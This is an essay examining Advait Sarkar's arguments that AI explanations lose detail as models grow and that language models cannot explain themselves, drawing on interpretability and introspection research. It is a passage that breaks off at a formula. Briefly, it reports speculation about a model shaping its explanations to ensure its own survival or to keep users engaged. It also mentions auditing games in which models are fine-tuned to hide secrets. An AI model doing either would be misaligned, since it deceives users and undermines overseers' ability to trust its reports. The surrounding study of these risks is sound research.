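# Advait Sarkar's skepticism about explainable AI and AI self-explanation

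## The two papers and what they mean by explanation

Explainable AI is a field of research that tries to give people an understandable account of what an AI system does and why. Much of the work concerns systems that score or sort, such as a bank's credit model or a classifier of medical images. Users can also ask a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, why it gave an answer, and it will write a fluent reply. Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft with honorary and affiliated lectureships at University College London and Cambridge, doubts both kinds of explanation in two short papers. He works in human-computer interaction, where he studies how to design interfaces for AI and how generative AI affects the way people think and work.

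In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022), Sarkar asked whether explanations can keep up as models grow. The paper appeared at a workshop he co-chaired, Transparency and Explanations in Smart Systems, at the IUI conference on intelligent user interfaces in Helsinki in March 2022. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024), he turned to what chatbots write about their own answers. He wrote it for the Human-Centered Explainable AI workshop at CHI 2024, a human-computer interaction conference in Honolulu. The workshop's organisers had raised a similar doubt in their announcement, *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* (2024), asking whether "opening the black box" was still a realistic goal for language models.

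Both papers are conceptual. Sarkar reasons from definitions, the way the systems work and other researchers' findings, and ran no experiments for either paper.

### Parameters, activations and tokens

Sarkar's arguments require only a little technical background. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay fixed while people use it. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while handling an input, so they vary from one input to the next.

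A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of "The cat sat on the", after which a model assigns high probability to "mat" or "chair" and almost none to "coffee". When a user asks the model to explain an answer, the request is added to the text and the model generates the explanation in the same way. The reason for the answer may well be somewhere in the weights and activations, but *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees the model uses it when generating the explanation.

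### Four questions about a refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate how likely each loan applicant is to default, and refuses anyone whose estimate is above 50 per cent. One applicant's estimate is 62 per cent, so the bank refuses her. A regulator may want to know how the model works in general. An auditor may ask what data the bank trained it on. The applicant wants to know why the model gave her that estimate, and the loan officer who signs the refusal letter mostly wants to know whether the estimate is right.

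In 2022 Sarkar observed that "explanation" usually refers to the applicant's question about a single prediction. By 2024 he gave more weight to the loan officer's question. He wrote that someone who gets a spreadsheet formula from an AI system needs to know what the formula does and how it works far more than how the language model came to write it. Answering one of these questions does not always answer the others, since a model can be right about an applicant for a bad reason.

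### Post-hoc methods and readable models

If the bank uses a large neural network, nobody can find the reason for the refusal by reading the model's parameters. The usual remedy is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact for a model that wasn't designed to be readable.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a popular method of this kind. LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, with a little less debt in one and two fewer credit accounts in another. It feeds each copy to the bank's model and records the model's estimate. Then it fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the real file.

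With invented figures, $1,000 less debt might lower the estimate from 62 to 49 per cent, and two fewer accounts instead might lower it to 58. Near this applicant, the fitted formula would then add about 13 points for each $1,000 of debt and 2 points for each account. The formula predicts 45 per cent for a copy with both changes, so if the bank's model returns 47, the error is two points. If f is the bank's model, g is the simple formula and π(z) is the closeness of an altered copy z to the real file, LIME searches for the g that minimises the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies. A further term keeps the number of features in g low enough for a person to understand.

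LIME doesn't use the internals of f, so it works on any model. But the formula holds only near one file, and if the model behaves very irregularly even there, no formula this simple will fit well. Within those limits, LIME can still reveal what a model relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

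Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which takes the difference between a model's prediction for one case and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the case's features using the Shapley value from game theory. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed saliency maps for image classifiers. These maps rank pixels by how strongly a small change in each would affect the score for a given class.

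Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects explaining black box models when the stakes are high. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If a tenth of the explanations are wrong, a reader can't tell whether to trust the one in front of them. Rudin would have the bank start with a model that people can read.

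This has worked in credit. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, built a readable model for a public challenge set by the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO). It sorts 23 features into ten groups, gives points within each group, turns each group's points into a probability of default and combines the ten probabilities. An applicant whose external risk score is 63 or lower, for instance, gets 1.799 points for that feature. Anyone can follow the arithmetic, and the model was about as accurate as the less readable ones they compared it with.

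Rudin's case is strongest for tabular data like this, where the columns already mean something. Sarkar doubted in 2022 that designers can always follow Rudin's advice. Text generation is an obvious hard case, because the next word can't be predicted from a short list of meaningful columns.

### Mechanismal explanations and exoplanations

In his 2024 paper, Sarkar uses "mechanismal explanation" for any explanation that represents facts about how a model arrives at its outputs, such as its structure, weights or training data. An "exoplanation" is a statement that looks like an explanation of AI output but is not and cannot be grounded in the mechanism that produced the output. The prefix comes from "exogenous", because the statement stands outside the process it describes. If the bank let a chatbot decide on loans and the applicant asked it why it had refused her, Sarkar would call the reply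 an exoplanation. He avoids "justification" and "rationalisation" because he thinks even those words imply more self-examination than takes place.

Because that definition includes the word "cannot", anyone who calls a chatbot's reply an exoplanation has already accepted that it could not reflect the mechanism, which is what Sarkar wants to establish. A more neutral term is self-explanation, meaning the text a language model writes when someone asks why it gave an answer. Researchers can then test whether every self-explanation is an exoplanation.

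His examples of mechanismal explanation also don't all quite fit his description of it. He lists LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, and describes such explanations as products of "introspection of the model". Saliency maps fit, since computing one means working backwards through the network's layers, but LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Sarkar himself noted in 2022 that LIME is deliberately designed to avoid the model's internal structure.

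LIME and saliency maps both come from measuring the model. Sarkar probably means "grounded" in this looser sense, since he also speaks of a grounded relation to a model's "processes and behaviour". But if facts about behaviour are enough, a self-explanation that correctly predicted how the model would treat altered inputs would also have some claim to be grounded.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

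Researchers who test explanations mostly use a different pair of terms. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

In another version of the loan example, the bank's model relies almost entirely on the applicant's postcode. The bank gives her file and the decision to a language model, which drafts a letter saying she was refused because of the size of her debts. She believes this because it is a common reason to refuse a loan. She pays off $1,000, applies again and is refused again. The explanation was plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst combination, and give the example of a judge who mistakes a convincing explanation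 of a reoffending score for the model's real reasoning.

Methods that do measure the model can fail in the same way. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Race was a factor in the fitted model, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history, in which case the fitted model approximated the scores by a different calculation. Sarkar's term "mechanismal" describes where an explanation comes from, so a mechanismal explanation can still be inaccurate.

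The opposite failure is an explanation that is accurate but teaches the applicant nothing. The bank could easily produce one by giving her every parameter of its model and every activation from the run on her file.

In a similar case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. "With $1,000 less debt you would have qualified" is an explanation of this type. Rudin uses nearly the same sentence as an example and doubts its value, partly because the smallest change that would help may differ from person to person.

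Faithfulness is also hard to measure, because asking people for their opinion of an explanation only measures its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg remark that if people already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Nor is an explanation proved faithful by helping people make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions without knowing anything about how it works.

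Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, and they propose asking whether one is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. In Sarkar's terms, a statement is either grounded in the mechanism or not, with no degrees in between. Recent work on language models has mostly kept the older terms. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), for example, starts from the observation that models' explanations are often plausible but may be unrelated to the computation behind the decision.

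*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* objects to this attention to mechanism. Someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that make sense of the answer, not a trace of activations. People cannot report the activity of their own neurons either. Sarkar accepts much of this. In one of his 2022 examples, an employee explains being late by saying that the bus was cancelled, which is a good explanation without any neuroscience.

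The objection only partly applies to the loan, however. The applicant does not care about activations, but a sound general argument against lending to people in debt would not satisfy her either. She wants to know which facts about her determined the decision. That is a question about what the model did, even if the answer can be coarse.

### The two theses

In a one-sentence summary of this work on his website, Sarkar writes that people generally cannot explain what large language models do, and that the models themselves are even less able to. The papers are more guarded, and in the second he grants that many techniques for mechanismal explanation of language models already exist.

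In 2022, Sarkar argued that explanations must leave out more and more as models grow, so explainability "may never win the race against complexity", though he added that this is "less problematic than it seems". In 2024, he argued that a language model's account of its own output does not currently reflect the process that produced the output, and could not do so if the model has no access to information about that process. He argued that the account may still help people think critically about the answer.

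## Why explanations lose detail as models grow

Sarkar's 2022 argument starts from the premise that a reader can absorb only so much from an explanation, while developers can keep enlarging their models.

1. Larger models perform better, so developers keep building them.
2. Too much information overwhelms people, which puts a ceiling on what an explanation can contain.
3. As models grow under that ceiling, explanations must compress more.
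4. Anything short of a full list of parameters and activations leaves out some of the information behind a prediction.
5. So explanations of larger models lose more detail and move further from the predictions they explain.

Suppose a reader will take in at most 200 words. For a model with 1 billion parameters, each word of the explanation has to cover 5 million of them. For a model ten times larger, each word has to cover 50 million, and keeping the original ratio would take 2,000 words. Sarkar accepts that pictures can sometimes convey more than text with less effort, but he thinks they only modestly increase how much an explanation can hold.

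### Does the lost detail matter?

The arithmetic is right, but a higher compression ratio doesn't by itself mean that an explanation has lost anything its reader needs. Suppose the bank replaces its credit model with one ten times larger, and both models refuse the applicant because of her debt. The same explanation, "With $1,000 less debt you would have qualified", can be true of both. The explanation gets worse only if the reason gets more complicated, for instance if the larger model treats debt differently for each combination of age, income and employer. A larger model has more room for such complications, but the number of parameters doesn't measure them. Sarkar himself mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained separately.

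One of Sarkar's analogies also weakens his argument. Engineers can model many aspects of fluid flow with the Navier-Stokes equations, which don't represent the fluid's individual particles. The equations stay the same length even if a larger pipe holds ten times as many molecules. Sarkar uses the example to suggest that parameters and activations may be at "the wrong level of abstraction" for explaining a model. If they are, counting them is a poor way to measure what an explanation has lost. He could fairly reply that the equations work because physicists found quantities, such as pressure and velocity, that predict the flow without tracking molecules. Nobody has yet found a complete set of such quantities for a large neural network.

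How much an omission matters also depends on who is using the explanation. In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) argue that an incomplete but faithful explanation is often enough, for example when it shows that a model relies on something irrelevant. They prefer it to a complete explanation that obscures the fault with detail. But they also note that a saliency map shows only the most important features, so it could omit a weaker influence that would reveal bias. Compression therefore poses a greater risk to an auditor looking for a small effect of ethnicity on lending than to a loan applicant.

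*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) supports a similar distinction formally. It treats an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates the model f. The complexity K of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Rao proves that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, then g and f must give different outputs for at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the short program for g would also compute f, and f would not be as complex as assumed. This makes Rudin's remark about perfect explanations precise, but it guarantees only one disagreement, which could be on an input very different from the applicant's file.

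Rao also shows that the best explanation of a given length is at least as accurate near one input as the best explanation of that length is across all inputs. If the bank's estimate can change by at most 13 points for each $1,000 of debt, then for any change in debt under $100 it stays within 1.3 points of 62 per cent, so a single number describes the model accurately there. Rao claims that local explanations remain very short for wider neighbourhoods too, but the proof divides the neighbourhood into small regions and doesn't count the bits needed to store a value for each. The definition is also a problem, because "About 62 per cent for anyone very like you" is short and accurate but gives the applicant no reason for the estimate.

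Sarkar made his argument about explanations of single predictions, but it is more convincing when applied to explanations of how the whole model works, such as a regulator might want.

### Do models have to be large?

Rudin disputes the premise that larger models perform better. On tabular data with meaningful columns, Rudin finds little difference in accuracy between neural networks and much simpler models, and calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, requires more than 130 factors, yet a three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes is equally accurate. Rudin also worked on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained more by reading its models, which exposed faults in the data that it could then correct.

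In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) gives a reason for this. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the "Rashomon effect." Noise strengthens the effect. Two loan applicants with identical files may differ in whether they repay, so no model can predict perfectly, and many end up with similar error rates. If so many models are nearly as good as the best one, some are likely to be simple. Rudin limits this claim to noisy problems. Recognizing objects in images involves little noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair, and Rudin grants that "unimaginably complex neural network models" now dominate vision and language.

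Crook and colleagues doubt the argument even in its general form. They object that nobody has shown that every field has a large set of good models or that such a set must contain a simple one. A large enough decision tree also becomes unreadable. And people who recognise a chair at a glance often can't write down the features they used, so designers can't build those features into a model by hand. Crook and colleagues add that finding the best decision tree is computationally very hard, but Rudin reports that software can now find small, accurate trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

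Sarkar replies only briefly to Rudin. He doubts that designers can always follow the advice, and he classifies it as denial in a longer comparison of reactions to the "explainability crisis" with the five stages of grief. He places Rudin and Breiman in denial, critics of high-stakes AI such as Kate Crawford in anger, and people who build simpler models or pass laws in bargaining. He finds depression mainly in the popular media, and acceptance among researchers who acknowledge that satisfactory explanations may not always be possible.

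Sorting opponents like this assumes that explainability is already lost, which Rudin disputes, so it doesn't answer them. Sarkar also sorts inconsistently, putting Rudin's general position under denial but a readable sleep apnoea model by Ustun and Rudin under bargaining. He cites Breiman as denying the trade-off, but Rudin quotes Breiman's statement that "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". When a reviewer found the paper's remedies unsatisfying, Sarkar answered that grief "leaves us unsatisfied and unconvinced", then apologised in a footnote for taking the reviewer slightly out of context.

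### Minds, motives, planets and training data

Besides compression, Sarkar doubts explanations because he expects models to approach the complexity of the human brain, and people can't fully explain even themselves. Their memories are imperfect and much of their thinking is unconscious. He concludes that nobody should expect a satisfactory explanation for every prediction of a "brain-scale" model. That is reasonable, but researchers can study a network in ways they can't study a person. They can record every activation, change one word of the prompt and run it again thirty times. As Sarkar stresses, people also explain themselves well enough for most purposes, because they can tell from context which of many causes to mention. For example, a boy who has eaten his brother's dessert knows that his mother wants a justification, so he says that his brother stole a sausage from him first.

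Sarkar also argues that no explanation is neutral, because even a mathematical one depends on somebody's choice of definition. With LIME, for example, somebody has to decide which altered files count as close to the real one. But once someone has chosen a question, such as whether the bank would have accepted the applicant with $1,000 less debt, the answer is right or wrong whoever asks. Sarkar's worry about motives is more serious. He imagines a recommender system that learns to explain its suggestions in whatever way keeps users engaged, and a future model that comes to favour explanations that ensure its own survival. The recommender case is plausible, since a developer who trains explanations on engagement will get persuasive ones. Sarkar gives no evidence for the survival case. Both worries apply mainly to explanations the model itself writes, and much less to measurements a researcher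 makes from outside.

People can inspect a neural network, but Sarkar doubts that this will help much. He compares it to the three-body problem in physics. Newton's equations describe how three bodies move under gravity, but they have no general solution, so physicists approximate the motion in many small steps. Sarkar thinks they must then explain a result by those steps and not by the equations. He is right that knowing every low-level rule doesn't give anyone a useful high-level description. The analogy is weaker, because an astronomer can explain why a star left the group without any formula, by saying that it passed close to two heavier ones. Also, a computer calculates a network's output directly from the parameters and the input, so the output isn't an approximate solution to equations that nobody can solve.

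The remaining place to look is the training data. Sarkar compares explaining a model without its data to explaining a river's course while ignoring the valley, but he considers the data too large for anyone to know. ImageNet, a widely used image dataset, has 14 million images. At 30 seconds per image, checking the labels would take about 117,000 hours, or nearly 300 days for fifty people working eight hours a day. A thousand people would need nearly four years just to read the text behind OpenAI's GPT-3. Developers may also withhold or destroy the data.

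Checking everything is rarely necessary, however. One person could check a random sample of 10,000 images in about ten days and estimate the share of wrong labels to within about one percentage point. A sample can miss rare faults, but people can search for those. For years, ImageNet included photographs of people with labels such as "loser" and much worse, and researchers found them when they looked for them. Withheld data is a bigger obstacle, because outsiders can't sample or search it.

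### What researchers can read inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a model's parameters and activations to work out how it computes its outputs. If large networks have an equivalent of pressure and velocity, this research should find it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) surveyed the field. Researchers can now extract features, which are patterns in the activations that match recognisable concepts. They can also trace some of the circuits that carry out particular tasks and change a model's behaviour by intervening on its internals.

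Many behaviours are still unexplained. Barez and colleagues call the step from a network to a human-readable account "inherently lossy", much as Sarkar did, but they add that nobody knows how much is lost, because measuring the loss would require an understanding of the original network that researchers lack. The computation needed to analyse a model also grows with its size, which is a separate problem from the length of the explanation. For a model with 9 billion parameters, training one kind of tool for tracing circuits can take thousands of GPU hours, and they regard the same work on the largest models as intractable.

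Researchers can need several attempts to explain how a model does even a narrow task. Three teams in turn explained how neural networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic, and each later team found the earlier work incomplete. Barez and colleagues also warn that capable models may learn to encode information in ways that are hard to analyze.

An incomplete tool could still help people predict what a model will do. In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They judged explanations by whether they help an observer predict what the model would do on a changed input, which is called counterfactual simulatability.

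Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks through them for unexpected behaviour and proposes causes. It tests each cause by editing the prompt, collecting 30 new responses and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs, usually with 10 to 15 different edits. A judge then scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

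In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9 for randomNum(10, 2), which returns numbers from 2 to 11. The parameter names caused the error. When CHIVE renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. They counted an edit as effective if it had moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it had moved the rate by at most 15. Opus worked either from the transcript alone or with up to five calls to one of three tools that read the model's activations:

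- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a free description of an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into a small number of features, each with a short label.

They repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Opus. The scores below are based on 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rates a random effective edit above a random ineffective one, so guessing would score 0.5.

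| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and both autoencoders made Gemini's predictions worse. The tools didn't help on a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Neither more tool calls nor a night of prompt optimisation by Claude Fable 5 made a difference.

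The tools usually described the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Of 479 effective edits, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only three. In one failure, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt because the user had named no channel. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. In other cases a tool's output corrected a wrong guess, and these gains roughly offset the losses.

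The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier tests called auditing games, in which researchers fine-tune a model to hide something, such as a secret word, and an auditor tries to discover it. The word stands out because it appears in the activations but not in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, which the predictor can already read.

The result applies only to tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that intervene on activations because an intervention comes close to running the experiment itself. Tools that trace circuits might recover the missing causal links. The study also included only behaviours with a concrete cause that editing the prompt could reveal, but interpretability matters most when no such edit exists.

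The study offers evidence both for and against Sarkar's argument. "The parameter names misled it" is a very short explanation for a model with 27 billion parameters, and it still identifies a cause that matters. However, the same 4,714 prompts produced 1,497 usable test items for a model with 8 billion parameters, 1,294 for Gemma and 1,076 for a model with 397 billion. The researchers say that more capable models show fewer behaviours with a concrete cause. Sarkar would expect this, but a drop of 28 per cent is small for a nearly fiftyfold growth in size, and three models of different designs are weak evidence.

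Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments to train models to predict their own behaviour. They showed Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B tens of thousands of edits and asked whether each would change what the model had done. Both models became much better at this, even on kinds of prompts they hadn't been trained on, and scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8 on new investigations. Training them to write explanations in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were confident, specific and often wrong.

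A model that predicts itself well doesn't necessarily have privileged access, meaning information about its own internal state that an outside observer couldn't get from its inputs and outputs. To test for this, the researchers trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict each of the two models, using the same data. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other learned to predict itself, so the researchers found no sign of privileged access. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reported an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, but in a narrower test where researchers plant a hint in the question.

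### Useful models come before explanations

Sarkar isn't alarmed by this, because people can use a model long before anyone can explain it. For centuries, astronomers predicted the movements of the planets with epicycles, small circles that travel along larger ones. The theory wrongly put the Earth at the centre, but its predictions were highly accurate. Astronomers could check those predictions against the sky, however, whereas the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

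Explanations also take programmers' time, computation and energy, and Sarkar expects most customers to prefer a cheaper or better model to a more explainable one. Most uses of AI are mundane, and he cites interviews and diary studies in which people rarely wanted explanations from recommender systems or search suggestions. The expense is a good reason not to explain everything. A thorough CHIVE investigation costs Karvonen and colleagues about $1.90, not counting running the model under study. That would be far too much to spend on every search suggestion but very little to spend on a refused loan.

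The argument that low-stakes uses don't need explanations is weaker for general models. Sarkar concedes that larger models tend to be more general, so the same model may be used for both low-risk and high-risk tasks. A chatbot that suggests films can also assess loan applications. Even if most of its conversations are about films, its developer can't dismiss the need for explanations. A bank that uses it for loans has a stronger reason than the developer to investigate it, but often can't access its parameters or training data.

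## Whether a language model can report how it reached an answer

If a chatbot refuses an applicant, a bank can ask the chatbot why, even if the bank can't inspect its parameters. Sarkar argues in his 2024 paper that the reply can't describe how the chatbot reached its decision.

1. The model produces O, and the user asks it to explain O.
2. To produce E, the model runs again and predicts one token after another, as it did for O.
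3. A true account of how the model produced O would have to draw on facts about that process, such as the activations, parameters or training data involved.
4. If the model has no access to those facts while it writes E, it is "theoretically impossible" for E to reflect them.

A user can ask for an answer and an explanation at once, as in "What is the capital of France? Explain your answer." The request for an explanation may change the answer, perhaps for the better, because the model takes the whole prompt into account. But Sarkar thinks the explanation is still not grounded in the mechanism that produced the answer. He calls such replies "simulacra" of rationalisation because they have only its form.

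The second step is true, but it doesn't show that E is wrong. A model also predicts one token after another when it correctly multiplies two numbers. The argument depends on the condition in the fourth step, which Sarkar doesn't show to be true. He relies instead on studies in which models misdescribed the causes of their answers, and concludes that "at present" such explanations don't work. He also mentions one study in which models ranked the importance of input words about as well as LIME did.

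### What a model can draw on when it writes an explanation

Most of today's language models are transformers, networks that process each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes numbers called keys and values from the token's activations and stores them in a cache. When the model processes a later token, each layer can use the keys and values it stored for all earlier tokens.

So if E follows O in the same conversation, the model writes E with access to numbers derived from the activations that produced O. Clearing the cache wouldn't change this much, because the same parameters would compute nearly the same numbers from the same text. The design of a transformer therefore doesn't rule out access to activations, but experiments are needed to show whether models use that access to describe themselves.

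### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, so a model could imitate such descriptions without detecting anything in itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing a model's activations in a known way and then asking the model about them.

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded the activations of Claude models at the end of prompts such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. The resulting list of numbers, or vector, represents the concept of dust. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its mind, added the vector to its activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

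A trial counted as a success only if the model named the concept correctly and reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, since afterwards it could have worked out the answer from its own words. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. In one failure, Lindsey injected the concept of the ocean, and the model denied detecting anything but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

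Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to Sarkar's O and E. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 which word came to mind as it read a sentence, then replaced its reply with a random word such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey added the vector for bread to the activations on the original sentence, the model more often said it had meant to say the word, although the text of the conversation was the same. Adding the vector only after the reply did not have a similar effect.

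The model's account of O therefore depended on activations from before O, but the same reply also included an invented explanation of why bread had come to mind.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested the cache more directly. They injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed a conversation's scripted first exchange. They removed the vector before asking the model about it, so information about the concept could reach the answer only through the cached keys and values.

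With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of a "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. They could also often recover which of nine concepts they had injected. Under the best of 24 prompts, predictions read from a late layer identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time and "death" 89 per cent of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

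The effect did not carry over to Llama-3.3-70B, where the document that helped Qwen lowered accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent. Injection also shifted Qwen's answers by up to 26 percentage points on unrelated questions that it often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Some of the "yes" answers may therefore come from general uncertainty, although uncertainty wouldn't let Qwen identify which concept the researchers had injected.

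### Do these models introspect?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that concept injection tests for privileged access, but they say introspection also requires the model to represent something about its own internal state, such as that its answer was a guess. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew unusually large. The rule would detect injections reliably without monitoring anything in the sense they mean.

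Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept but they left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they often reported an injected thought in this condition too. The researchers then let the models choose a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. The researchers couldn't run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, because only Anthropic can alter their activations.

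Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments without injections, including one in which Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in Llama-3.1-8B. After seeing some labelled examples, Llama could often label new sentences correctly. But a simple classifier did at least as well using only input embeddings, the fixed numbers that stand for each token before the model processes it, so Llama could have done the task from the sentences alone. When Singh and colleagues used labels that no longer followed the sentences' meaning, Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always choosing the more common label.

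These results weaken the claim that models introspect in a strong sense, but they don't establish the premise of Sarkar's impossibility argument, which is that facts about how the model produced O are unavailable when it writes E. The injection experiments found that some of these facts are available and can change E even when the text stays the same. The gaslight result still raises a practical problem for self-explanation, because a model that can't distinguish a change in its activations from a sentence in its prompt will have trouble identifying which of them caused its answer.

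### Training models to explain their computations

Models might make better use of this access with training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, researchers trained a copy of a model to predict the results of experiments on the original. In one test, they gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as "Hint: B". The copy had to predict whether removing the hint would change the original's answer, and to what. It was exactly right 8.9 per cent of the time before training and 83.4 per cent afterwards. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, scored 58.1 per cent.

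In another test, the researchers took activations from the prompt "Rome is the capital of", inserted them while the model processed "Paris is the capital of", and recorded whether its next word changed. After training, the copy predicted the outcome exactly in 64 per cent of cases, up from 5 per cent. Llama reached 54 per cent. The effects of such insertions are facts about the mechanism by Sarkar's own definition, and a language model stated them in words.

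However, the copy's lead over Llama may come from similarity rather than privileged access to itself. When the researchers trained models to describe what features inside Llama-3.1-8B represent, its close relative Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse on most measures. Song and colleagues, whose work Lindsey summarises, found that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, but have no further advantage when predicting themselves. The CHIVE experiments also showed no sign of privileged access.

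Training can also give a model knowledge of what is in its parameters. Lindsey describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly chosen weights for different attributes. The model could then state those weights accurately without seeing any of its choices. But it may have learned the weights as facts about itself, without observing anything while it chose.

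### Do ordinary self-explanations predict behaviour?

Few users ask about injected concepts, and the chatbots they use haven't necessarily had this sort of training. If LIME's formula counts as grounded because it predicts the model's outputs on altered inputs, the self-explanations users do get can be judged by whether they predict those outputs too.

LIME's formula predicts well because someone measured the model, whereas a self-explanation might predict well only because it contains sensible remarks about loans that any other model could have made. A fair test therefore has to compare a model's own explanations with an outsider's.

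Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make yes-or-no decisions and explain them. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The researchers paired each question with a similar case from the same dataset, usually a real person who differed in at most two features, which gave 7,000 pairs. Five other models then predicted the original model's decision on the second case, first without its explanation of the first decision and then with it.

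If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without explanations and A₁ their accuracy with them, the normalized simulatability gain is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

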